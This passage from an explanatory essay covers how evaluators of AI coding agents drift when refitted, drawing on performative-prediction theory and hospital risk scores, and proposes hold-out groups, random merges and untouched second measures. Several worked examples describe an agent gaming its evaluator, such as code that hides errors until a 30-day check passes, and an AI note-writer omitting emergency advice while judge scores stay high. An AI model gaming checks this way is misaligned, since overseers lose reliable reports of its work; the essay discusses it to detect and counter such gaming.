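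To address one part of the problem, Courty and Marschke suggest measuring on a random date that the centres cannot predict. The software team could check each change at a random age between 30 days and a year. Suppose an agent's code hides its errors for 40 days, then fails, and someone reverts it. A 30-day check would record every such change as a success, while the random check would catch about 97% of them. But the average wait would be more than six months, and a badly written change to a part of the program that nobody uses would pass on any date.

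To measure maintainability, the team could use an outcome that is harder to fake, such as the time an engineer needs to make a small planned modification to the code. Hidden errors and tangled logic would tend to lengthen that time. But if each label takes an engineer an hour, the team will have far fewer labels than 30-day records. The agent could also shorten the measured time by making the most likely modifications easy and neglecting the rest, so the team would have to keep varying the modifications.

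## Drift when the evaluator influences its own outcome data

A later or more robust outcome measure helps when a policy games the measure, but not when the evaluator's own predictions change the outcomes. Suppose the software team shows each change's predicted survival next to the code. Colleagues act on the prediction, so later outcomes depend partly on earlier predictions. The team then refits the calibration map on those outcomes. Researchers use the term "performativity" when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologize" performs the act of apologizing.

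*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that performativity overlaps with Goodhart's law but does not require anyone to manipulate a measure. If a navigation service forecasts that a road will be quiet and sends everyone leaving a concert down it, the road fills up and the forecast fails, even though no driver tried to game it.

### How predictions get into the outcome record

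A prediction can bring about the success it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video site that prominently displays a video it predicts a visitor will like, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. In the team's repository, colleagues who see that a change has a high predicted survival may check other code first when something breaks. They may also build more code on top of the change, which makes it harder to revert.

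Low predictions can come true in the same way. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted survival from a model is at least 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Such patients stop getting ECMO and more of them die, so the retrained model predicts 0%. If the treatment improves in the meantime, the hospital's data on these patients will not show it.

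A warning can prevent the failure it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the pressure holds, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Similarly, suppose a team reverts 40% of changes to its payment code and 10% of other changes. It assigns a second reviewer to any change with a predicted risk above 30%, and reversions of payment changes fall to 15%. If the team refits the evaluator only on the latest outcomes, the predicted risk for payment changes falls to 15%, the team drops the second review, reversions return to 40%, and the cycle repeats.

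The evaluator also determines which outcomes exist. A bank that refuses loans above a certain predicted risk never learns whether the refused applicants would have repaid, and the software team has no 30-day record for changes it did not merge. Suppose the agent produces 100 kinds of change, all with a true survival rate of 80%. The team collects ten outcomes for each kind and keeps merging only the kinds for which at least seven of the ten changes survived. About 12 kinds will fall short by chance. The team stops merging them, so it gets no new outcomes to correct its underestimates. It keeps merging the kinds it overestimates, so refitting corrects only those errors. Labelling a random sample of merged changes does not help, because the missing outcomes are for changes the team did not merge.

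If reviewers make exceptions, the record can also be too favourable. Suppose half of all changes that score 60 would survive if merged, but reviewers merge only the one in five that look sound, and 80% of those survive. A map fitted on merged changes then predicts 80% survival for a score of 60. If the team then merges all such changes automatically, only half of them will survive.

### When repeated refitting settles

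Economists worried about this problem long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in the 1950s that there is always some forecast that would come true even if published, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps. On a graph of outcomes against forecasts, both between 0 and 1, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

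Their proof does not provide a way to find that forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) examines whether ordinary refitting finds it. In the paper, θ denotes the parameters of a predictive model, and D(θ) denotes the distribution of data that appears once an operator uses that model. At each refit, the operator chooses the parameters with the smallest average loss (prediction error) on the data that the previous model produced. A model is stable if refitting it on its own data leaves it unchanged.

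Take one kind of code change, and suppose that 40% of such changes would survive if nobody saw a prediction. Each ten percentage points of predicted survival make colleagues more reluctant to revert, which adds five points to actual survival. Refitting then follows the rule

next prediction = 0.4 + 0.5 × current prediction.

The first map, fitted before anyone saw a prediction, predicts 0.4. Once the team displays that figure, 60% of the changes survive, so the second map predicts 0.6. Later maps predict 0.7 and 0.75, and the predictions approach 0.8. Calibration is perfect at 0.8, because 80% of the changes then survive. But only 40% would survive without the prediction, so the evaluator itself causes half of the recorded success.

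The pattern depends on the size and direction of the effect. In the lower two rows of the table, the team predicts the risk that a change will be reverted, and a higher prediction makes colleagues check it more carefully.

| Effect of the prediction | Next prediction | First four predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the outcome mildly | 0.4 + 0.5 × current | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 | Settles at 0.8 |
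| Raises the outcome strongly | 0.4 + 1.2 × current | 0.4, 0.88, 1.46, 2.15 | Grows without limit |
| Lowers the risk mildly | 0.6 − 0.5 × current | 0.6, 0.3, 0.45, 0.375 | Oscillates, then settles at 0.4 |
| Lowers the risk strongly | 0.6 − 1 × current | 0.6, 0, 0.6, 0 | Oscillates forever |

Unlimited growth is possible only for an outcome such as viewing time. A survival rate would rise to 100% and stay there.

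Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

- ε is the sensitivity, the most that the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. They measure this movement as the average distance by which someone would have to shift the points of one distribution to turn it into the other.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If γ is large, the data pin the parameters down firmly, and a small shift in the data moves the best fit only a little.
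- β measures how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point or the parameters move by one unit. If β is large, a small shift in the data can move the best fit a long way.

Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. With squared error on a single number, γ and β are equal, so the condition for convergence is that ε is below 1. In the first row of the table, ε is 0.5, and the distance to 0.8 halves with every refit. Perdomo and colleagues found cases where refitting never converges once ε reaches γ/β, so the condition cannot be relaxed in general. The payment code breaks the condition because its reversion rate jumps when the prediction crosses 30%, and no finite ε can describe that jump.

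The theorem assumes that the same model always produces the same data. But colleagues' trust in the scores may build up over months, and then the effect of a prediction also depends on earlier predictions.

Pooling the outcomes of all rounds, which worked well against over-optimisation in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, also damps the oscillation. In the last row of the table, with equal numbers of labels per round, the prediction would go from 0.6 to 0.3 and stay there. But pooling only slows a self-fulfilling drift. In the first row, the prediction after three refits would be 0.58 instead of 0.75, and still rising toward 0.8.

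### Why a stable map need not be a good one

In the earlier gaming example, refitting settled on a threshold that still accepted many bad changes, although a higher threshold would have rejected them all. Perdomo and colleagues call a model optimal if no model has a lower error when each is measured on the data its own use produces. They show with a biased coin example that stable and optimal models can differ.

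In a version with two kinds of code change, the better kind survives 70% of the time without predictions and the worse kind 30%. Each point by which a prediction departs from 50% moves survival by 0.2 points in the same direction. The stable map predicts 75% and 25%, which match the resulting survival rates. A map that predicts 83% and 17% is wrong, since the resulting rates are about 77% and 23%. Its average squared error is still slightly smaller, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because it pushes outcomes further from 50%, which makes them easier to predict.

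Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Here, steering reduces the prediction error partly by making the weaker changes fail more often. The optimal map in this theory is therefore not necessarily the better one for the software team, whose goal neither definition includes.

When predictions have little influence, stable and optimal parameters are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that they lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. This supports ordinary refitting when ε is small. However, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic note in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that L is often so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

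They also show that refitting can converge to the worst possible model when ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range where convergence is certain. If γ and β are 1 and ε is 0.8, each refit in their example is the best response to the previous round's data and multiplies the model's single parameter by 0.8. The loss on the model's own data is −0.3 times the square of the parameter. Starting from 1, the parameter falls to 0.8, then 0.64, and approaches 0. The loss rises from −0.30 to −0.19, then −0.12, and approaches its maximum of 0.

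Good calibration is also weak evidence of success because predictions can pass every calibration test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves this. It also proves that an operator can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however strongly the predictions influence a bounded outcome, and even if the outcome responds in jumps. The method may have to choose some predictions at random.

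In an extreme case, colleagues trust the evaluator so completely that a change's chance of survival equals the evaluator's prediction. If it predicts 50% for every change, half of them survive. The predictions are perfectly calibrated for every group of changes, but they don't distinguish one change from another. Predicting 100% for every change would be just as well calibrated and would never be wrong. In both cases, the outcomes would contain no information about code quality.

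### When the policy adapts as well

So far the policy has stayed the same. If developers also train it on the scores, the gap between outcome and goal can grow from round to round. Targeting a fixed outcome measure also produces a gap, but refitting leaves that gap unchanged.

The quality-and-pleasing example needs two changes to show this. The goal is still quality − 0.5 × pleasing. But pleasing now stands for a confident, tidy style, and its effect on the outcome depends on the evaluator. Colleagues who see that this style earns high scores come to trust it, and revert such changes less often. Let w be the evaluator's current weight on pleasing, and let

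outcome = quality + (0.4 + 0.5 × w) × pleasing.

Refitting sets the next weight to 0.4 + 0.5 × w, the same rule as before. Suppose also that each extra unit of either feature takes the agent more effort than the last, so training leads it to produce one unit of quality and w units of pleasing.

| Refits so far | Weight on pleasing | Outcome | Goal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
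| 1 | 0.40 | 1.24 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.42 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 1.53 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Many | 0.80 | 1.64 | 0.60 | 1.04 |

If the evaluator had no influence on colleagues, the weight would stay at 0.4 and the gap at 0.36. The feedback makes the gap almost three times as large. If the feedback strength were above 1 instead of 0.5, the gap would grow without limit. As with a fixed outcome measure, the gap would also widen if the agent learned to please with less effort.

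An audit of the residuals would reassure the team, because the work would appear to keep improving as the map became more accurate. After the first refit, outcomes are 0.08 better than the map predicts. After the second they are 0.06 better, and eventually they match the predictions exactly.

### Risk scores in hospitals

The best-studied parallel is in medicine, where hospitals use risk scores to guide treatment and later refit the scores on the resulting records. Patients don't train against the score, so this evidence covers feedback without a policy that adapts to the score.

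Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse what they call naive updating. An analyst records patients' characteristics before doctors intervene and their outcomes afterwards, then fits a new score that replaces the old one. Suppose a drug increases the risk of an emergency admission. The first score reflects this, so doctors take high-risk patients off the drug. The next score links the prescriptions on file to outcomes among people who have since stopped taking the drug, so it underestimates the danger. A similar error could occur with influenza vaccination if health officials saw a low risk among vaccinated people and concluded that vaccination was no longer necessary.

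Liley and colleagues prove that when higher scores lead to more intervention and intervention lowers risk, repeated updating has exactly one fixed point. If, near that fixed point, an increase in predicted risk lowers the real risk by at least as much, the predictions end up alternating between two values unless the first score starts exactly at the fixed point. In one of their examples, predictions settle for some patients and keep alternating for others, even though the same score and intervention rule apply to all of them.

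They also show that a better-fitting method can lead to worse observed performance, so a hospital might reject an update that is an improvement. Even when updating converges, it does not generally prevent as many bad outcomes as the available treatment could. They think this happens because naive updating treats errors caused by interventions as changes in the underlying system. They say naive updating is fine when nobody acts on the score.

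A simulation by Vaid and colleagues (2023), using data on 130,000 critical-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, suggests how large the damage could be. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. Specificity is the share of surviving patients for whom the model raises no alarm. The researchers held sensitivity, the share of deaths that the model flags, at 90% (HealthDay, 2023), so the retrained model raised more false alarms to catch the same share of deaths.

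The loss arises because treatment saves some of the patients the first model flags. The records then show severely ill people who survived, so the retrained model learns a weaker link between severity and death.

One model can also distort the outcome data for another. When Vaid and colleagues built a mortality model after a model for acute kidney injury was already in use, the mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When they introduced the two together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The software team would face this problem if a security scanner had prompted programmers to repair risky code. A survival map fitted on the results would rate such code as safe, and would be wrong once the team switched the scanner off.

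The admissions in this study were real, but the researchers simulated doctors' responses to the models, so the size of each loss depends on how strong they assumed those responses were. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* notes that retraining can improve performance at first by adapting the model to changing conditions. In the same article, Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's senior authors, warns against concluding that predictive models are unreliable and says they need regular maintenance.

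### Calibrated before and after

A model that stays calibrated after a hospital starts to use it might seem to be a success. Under certain assumptions it is useless, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Their theorem assumes the following:

- A single feature divides patients into two groups, and both the treatment and the outcome are yes-or-no.
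- Before the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- With the model, doctors treat exactly those patients whose predicted chance of the outcome exceeds a threshold, and this means treating one group and not the other.
- The mix of the two groups stays the same.
- The model is calibrated on the old data, and nobody refits it.

The model then stays calibrated if and only if, in each group, either the treatment did not change or the treatment has no average effect. The two groups get different treatment, so the model must give them different predictions. If the model is calibrated on both the old and the new data, each group's prediction equals both its old and its new outcome rate. So neither group's rate changed, and any change in treatment had no average effect.

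The payment code fits these assumptions. The map predicted reversion rates of 40% and 10%, and the second review cut the 40% rate to 15%. The map now overestimates the risk of payment changes by 25 points because its warning worked. The prediction would have stayed accurate only if the extra reviews had no effect. A team that judged the map by its residuals would discard it because its warning had reduced reversions.

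The theorem does not cover the map that settled at 80%, because that map was not calibrated before the team used it. At that point, only 40% of those changes survived. The theorem also does not cover a team that uses scores only to choose which changes to merge. An unmerged change has no outcome, and a calibrated threshold can improve such choices, as it did when the judge's errors were pure noise. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave to future work features with more than two values and earlier treatment that varied between patients.

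A model's ranking accuracy can also mislead, because it can improve when use of the model harms patients. In another of the researchers' examples, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy only to patients with the longest expected survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. Their survival gets worse, which widens the difference between the groups and helps the model separate survivors from non-survivors. In the researchers' simulations, such harmful models could improve by more than 0.1 on the usual measure of ranking, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect order. A software team would make the same mistake if it withheld review from difficult changes because they were likely to fail anyway.

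### What retraining can recover

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, a paper from July, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Hardt assumes that

average outcome = a × stable signal + b × prediction,

where the stable signal is whatever affects the outcome independently of the model, such as the quality of a video. The rule 0.4 + 0.5 × current has this form, with 0.4 as the stable part and b = 0.5. Plain retraining on squared error converges when b lies between −1 and 1, and the result is the stable part divided by 1 − b, here 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

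Earlier theory offered little when feedback was strong. Hardt proves that retraining can still recover the ranking of items by their stable signal if the operator adds a penalty on large predictions. With a penalty of strength δ, the rule becomes

next prediction = (stable part + b × current prediction) / (1 + δ),

which converges whenever b is smaller in size than 1 + δ. For the diverging row of the table, where b is 1.2, a penalty of 1 makes the prediction settle at 0.5. An item with half the stable signal would settle at 0.25, so the order is right. The level is not, because an item with a prediction of 0.5 has an actual outcome of 1.0. An operator who needs a calibrated threshold would have to correct for this.

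The operator can also rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. This recovers the ranking for positive feedback of any strength, unless the first predictions point in exactly the opposite direction to the signal. In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90% on the site's own ranking and 10% on quality, and retraining still eventually settles on quality. But the bound on the remaining error shrinks by only a tenth per round, so halving it takes about seven refits, or nine months for the software team at 40 days per refit.

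Perhaps most usefully, the team can calculate the strength of the feedback from two refits. The predictions rise from 0.4 to 0.6 and then to 0.7, so the ratio of the two steps is b = 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. The stable part is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The team could therefore discover, long before the predictions settled, that half of its eventual 80% would be its own effect.

This calculation ignores noise in the labels. With 100 outcomes per round for one kind of change, the estimate of b has a standard error of roughly 0.3. Reducing that to 0.1 would take more than 1,000 outcomes per round. The method also fails if something else changes between rounds, such as task difficulty, because the team cannot separate the effect of that change from its own influence.

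The ranking is reliable only if the feedback is equally strong for all kinds of work. Suppose that without predictions, 40% of one agent's changes would survive and 60% of another's would, but b is 0.5 for the first agent and 0.1 for the second, perhaps because colleagues know the second agent's work well and ignore its scores. Plain retraining settles on predictions of 80% for the first agent and 67% for the second, so the worse agent ranks higher. Hardt's two-refit calculation would still work if the team did it separately for each agent.

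A stable signal can also differ from the goal. If code that hides its errors survives for 30 days regardless of what the evaluator predicts, hiding errors is part of the stable signal, and retraining will converge on an evaluator that favors such code.

Hardt's proofs hold however the mix of work changes from round to round, provided that every kind of work still appears in the data. A team that merges only what its map approves breaks this condition. In the example with 100 kinds of change, no number of retraining rounds can recover the 12 kinds that the team stopped merging by mistake.

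## Telling the failures apart and adding what recalibration lacks

Merging a few rejected changes at random would let the software team recover the kinds of change it dropped by mistake. Other failures that survive recalibration also have remedies, which require labels, take time or let in some bad code. To choose one, the team has to work out which failure it faces, mainly from the residuals.

### What each failure does to the residuals

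| Failure | Pattern in the residuals | Does recalibration remove the pattern? | What the team must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the score (regressional) | An overestimate that grows smoothly with the score | Yes | A more accurate evaluator, if the team also wants better choices |
| Unfamiliar work (extremal) | Residuals near zero in the familiar range, then a sudden overestimate at high scores | Only with labels from the new range and a map that can fall | Checks by score band, random acceptance, human review of unfamiliar work |
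| A feature that does not cause the outcome (causal) | An overestimate that appears after someone deliberately raises the feature | On average, though often not the reward for raising the feature | An experiment that varies the feature at random |
| Gaming by an agent (adversarial) | An overestimate that returns soon after each refit | Until the next trick | Tests that are hard to fake, and checks that are faster than the outcome |
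| A targeted outcome measure | None | There is nothing to remove, and refitting can do harm | A second outcome measure, kept out of fitting and training |
| An evaluator that influences outcomes | Residuals that shrink or change sign from one refit to the next, or none | Often, but the influence remains | A comparison group that the evaluator never influences |

The smooth pattern is easiest to see in raw scores, before a calibration map has corrected them.

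Landesberg and Narayan add a check that detects unfamiliar work without knowing its outcomes. If more than 5% of a new agent's scores fall outside the range of the labelled work, they decline to state a level for that agent until labels cover the gap. When the labels stopped at a score of 8 and the new agent's changes scored 9 and 10, this check would have flagged the problem on the first day. It misses unfamiliar work whose scores fall within the labelled range.

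### Signs with more than one cause

Accuracy can drop suddenly because the evaluator is being applied to different cases, even if neither the evaluator nor the policy has changed. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, describe a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts. In the model's first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the figure jumped to 136. The hospital had started applying the model to a much broader group of patients, and for the original group the figure was still about 22.

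In their second example, readmissions seemed to be falling relative to a model's predictions, which could mean either that care had improved or that the model had become less accurate. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, list four possible reasons for such a change: the treatment the model prompts, new habits among staff, a different mix of cases, and real drift.

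The team's residuals are ambiguous in similar ways. An overestimate of the same size at every score could come from harder tasks, or from an agent that submits the best-scoring of 100 wordings. A break at high scores could come from unfamiliar work, or from a judge that sometimes misreads an ordinary change badly. An engineer who reads 20 of the changes can probably tell which cause is responsible.

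An overestimate that keeps returning suggests adaptation, but it could also be due to chance. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, five overestimates in a row would occur one time in 32, and at 40 days per refit, seeing five would take more than six months. The team can find out faster by keeping a copy of the agent that it no longer trains and giving that copy a random share of the tasks. Harder tasks or a badly fitted map would affect both versions, whereas adaptation would produce an overestimate only for the version still in training.

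Residuals near zero are the most ambiguous sign of all. They fit a sound evaluator, a targeted outcome and a self-fulfilling prediction equally well.

### How many labels a check needs

For a test at 5% significance with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real error), the number of labels is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the residuals / error to detect)².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the power. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the team wants to detect a mean residual of 0.05, it needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 / 0.05)², or about 196 labels per policy. With 50 labels, it could reliably detect only a mean residual of about 0.10 or larger.

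The team's outcome is yes or no, so its residuals vary more. At a standard deviation of 0.4, the team needs about 500 labels, which means two and a half months of merged changes plus the 30-day wait. Testing several agents takes more labels because each test is another chance of a false alarm. Landesberg and Narayan tested four policies and set the significance level at 1.25% for each, which raises the number of labels needed per policy from 196 to about 280.

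Checking each score band separately can find errors that cancel in the overall mean, but it takes more labels. If the team divides 196 labels among ten bands, each band has about 20, and an error has to reach 0.16 before the team has an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting an error of 0.05 in every band would take 1,960 labels, or about 3,300 after correcting for ten tests.

The team could use fewer labels by concentrating them on the scores where it makes its decisions. For example, it could put 200 of 400 labels in the top fifth of scores. It would then need to weight the results when computing the overall average, because the sample would contain too many high scorers.

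### Merging some changes regardless of score

Checks on merged changes cannot show whether the team rejects good work. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies a harder case, in which outcomes exist only for selected people and the population also shifts. The data can then misrepresent the people an operator will use the model on.

Merging a random sample of the changes that would otherwise be rejected supplies the missing outcomes. Suppose the agent proposes 400 changes a month and the team merges the 200 that score highest, of which 160 survive. The team also merges one in 20 of the rest at random, and five of those ten survive. Each of the ten represents 20 lower-scoring changes, so the estimated survival rate for all the agent's work is (160 + 5 × 20) / 400, or 65%. This works only if reviewers don't veto the randomly chosen changes that look bad, since vetoes would make the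 record too favourable again.

In this example, the lottery causes about five reversions a month, and collecting 100 labels takes ten months. The team can speed this up by drawing mostly from changes just below the threshold, where a correction is most likely to alter a decision. It should exclude changes that could destroy customer data, but then it learns nothing about the judge's errors on them. The lottery also gives a malicious vendor a one-in-20 chance of having a change accepted even though the judge detected the trick.

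Reading rejected work is safer than using it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends that, in hospitals where AI judges check AI-written notes, clinicians review random samples of the notes that the judge passes and those it rejects. Referring only uncertain cases to clinicians is not enough, because a judge cannot refer an error it does not recognise. The reviewers should not see the judge's verdict; in a mammography study the paper cites, wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. An engineer's opinion of a rejected change is quick and harmless to get, but it is a different measure from the change's 30-day survival.

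### A comparison group that never sees the scores

Random acceptance does not help if colleagues treat a change differently because of its score. The team then needs a comparison group of changes whose scores nobody sees. The judge still scores these changes in the background, engineers review them as they would without a judge, and the team fits the map only on their outcomes. In the self-fulfilling example, where predictions settled at 80%, this group would show that 40% of changes survive when nobody sees the predictions.

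*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) develops this method for medical risk scores. One example is a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. In the proposed design, a random group of women receives no score and gets the best care available without one. Patients who had a score but no treatment can't replace this group, because the score influenced who went untreated.

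People in the group bear a cost, since their doctors have less information. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n),

where n is the size of the group, N the number of people in total, k₁ the cost per person without a score, and k₂(n) the cost per person with a score fitted on n people. Suppose the team handles 2,400 changes a year. Colleagues revert 20% of them if nobody sees a prediction, and 15% + 1/n if they see predictions from a map fitted on n changes. A group of 50 then leads to about 410 reversions, a group of 219 to 381, and a group of 1,000 to 411. The best size is 219, and it only doubles if the number of changes quadruples.

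Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare three ways to form a hold-out group. Simple random sampling gives the least biased data, but withholds a useful score from people without their consent. Choosing whole hospitals at random keeps care equal within each hospital, but the group may be unrepresentative. Asking for volunteers respects people's choice, but usually produces a biased sample. They consider a hold-out group hard to justify where it could cause direct harm, even with consent.

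Consent matters less for code changes, but colleagues may learn what the judge scores highly and apply it to changes with hidden scores. Hiding scores for whole repositories reduces this problem but leaves the team with fewer independent units to compare.

A smaller experiment can show whether predictions influence outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign yes-or-no predictions at random and compare the outcomes of the two groups. Their formula gives a minimum of 12 changes per group if the survival rates are 40% and 80%, and about 540 if they are 75% and 80%. At these sizes the expected difference only just reaches significance, so a test would miss it about half the time. Reaching 80% power takes roughly twice as many changes. The experiment also requires showing colleagues made-up predictions, and it could miss an effect that raises survival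 for some kinds of change and lowers it for others.

### Monitoring without a comparison group

Hospitals often cannot withhold a score once it is part of normal care. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows that the ordinary statistics then become misleading. In its simulations, the alerts led doctors to treat an additional 16% of patients. Although the model's performance stayed constant, its measured sensitivity was off by about 40%, and the share of its alerts that proved correct by about 65%. The more bad outcomes the alerts prevented, the worse the model looked. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) describes the same problem and compares predictions with the outcomes patients would have had without treatment.

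Ansari and colleagues estimate those outcomes by calculating how much the model changed the overall rate of bad outcomes:

effect of the model = effect of treatment on patients treated after the launch × their share − the same product before the launch.

They divide this effect by the share of patients with an alert and subtract the result from the observed rate among those patients. In the payment code example, suppose the evaluator flags 20% of all changes, and a second review lowers their reversion rate by 25 percentage points. Nobody did second reviews before, so the evaluator's overall effect is −0.25 × 0.2 = −0.05. The observed reversion rate among flagged changes is 15%, so the corrected rate is 0.15 + 0.05/0.2 = 40%, which is the true risk without the second review.

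The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of how many reversions the review prevents. If the team believed that the review prevented 15 percentage points of reversions instead of 25, the corrected rate would be 30%. To estimate the effect from ordinary records, the team must have recorded everything that influences both which changes get a second review and which changes fail, and no test can confirm that it has. Ansari and colleagues also assume that the model affects care only through its alerts. If that is true, outcomes for cases without an alert need no correction, so the team can at least monitor its unflagged changes directly.

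A threshold can supply the missing estimate. If changes with a predicted risk above 30% get a second review, those at 31% and 29% should be nearly alike except for the review, so comparing their outcomes gives the review's effect. This method is called regression discontinuity. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact* (2025) simulates it for risk models that hospitals update over time. Every change that would have been reviewed still is. But the method uses only changes near the threshold, and review may affect riskier changes differently. Poursoltan and colleagues prefer randomisation where it is feasible. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, also covers methods that work with data the model has already influenced, including one that tries to separate drift caused by the model from drift with outside causes.

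### An outcome kept out of fitting and training

When the agent targets the outcome measure, even a perfect comparison group won't reveal the problem. The team needs a second measure that nobody has used to fit the evaluator or train the agent, such as the time an engineer takes to make a small planned change to the code. If survival rises while the second measure gets worse, the agent has probably found a way to raise survival without improving the code.

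Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes notes of patients' visits and omits from one note the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The judge's rubric does not cover follow-up advice, so the note passes. If the hospital keeps whichever AI instructions earn the highest scores, such omissions can become more common while the scores hold steady. Calibration cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks, so only clinicians who check notes against the visit would notice the omissions. In a study they cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one judge, but also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

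The comparison mostly takes people's time. If modification time, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, has a standard deviation of 0.25, the team needs about 44 changes from each agent to have an 80% chance of noticing that the new agent's code is 0.15 worse than the old agent's. At an hour per change, that is about 88 hours of engineering.

Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that a sealed test set stops being independent once its results guide revisions, and that rotating the cases does not prevent this. The objection is correct and covers two problems. The first is that a team comparing many agents on the same 44 changes selects for luck. Fresh changes solve this, and there are ways to reuse old ones safely. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a method that limits how much an analyst learns from held-out data. As *The Generic Holdout* (2018) explains, the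 analyst learns something about those data only when a finding fails to match them. The number of failed findings the method can tolerate grows with the square of the number of held-out items.

The other problem is that the second measure has flaws of its own, and decisions based on it will favour agents that exploit them. New cases do not help with this, but the team can reduce the selection pressure by using the measure only as a veto. Suppose the scores of 20 candidate agents on this measure follow a normal distribution. The best one will score, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the team instead chooses by other criteria and uses the measure only to reject the worst 5%, the remaining agents will average 0.11 standard deviations above the mean, which is about a seventeenth as much pressure on the measure's flaws.

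This advantage disappears if the team keeps retraining a rejected agent until it passes. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend basing release decisions on cases not used to choose the candidate, or on a preset protocol that limits feedback from repeated tests. They note that the feasibility and benefits of their specific requirements still need testing.

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, reaches a similar view of secret measures in organisations. People infer a secret measure from the rewards they receive, so it works best if managers use it once and then change it. Choosing the weights of several measures at random, or after the work is done, also makes gaming harder. These methods delay feedback and can seem unfair, which matters more for a vendor than for a model in training. In both cases, the team should expect a withheld measure to become less effective and plan to replace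 it.

### How often to refit

Frequent refitting keeps the map current but leaves few labels for each refit. Suppose the team collects 100 labels a month, outcomes arrive after 30 days, and the true survival rate drifts by one percentage point a month. If each refit uses only the labels collected since the last one, the typical errors in the average prediction, in percentage points, are as follows. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors from drift and from having few labels.

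| Time between refits | Error from too few labels | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 8.3 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| 1 month | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 3 months | 2.3 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Refitting every two months is best here, and any interval from one to three months is nearly as good. If survival drifted by three points a month, the best interval would be about three weeks.

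Shorter intervals between refits work better against fast gaming, because the loss from a spreading trick grows with the square of the delay. Longer intervals work better against self-fulfilling predictions, although without a comparison group, waiting only postpones the drift. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues find that an operator with more cases should both enlarge the comparison group and refit more often, each in proportion to the cube root of the number of cases. With eight times as many cases, a team would double the size of the comparison group and refit twice as often.

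Davis and colleagues note that retraining a whole model can overfit recent data and may do no better than recalibrating it. The team could therefore refit the map every two months and retrain the judge only when refitting is no longer enough. Davis and colleagues also point out that a statistically significant error may be too small to matter. For example, a two-point error in scores far from the merging threshold would not change any decisions.

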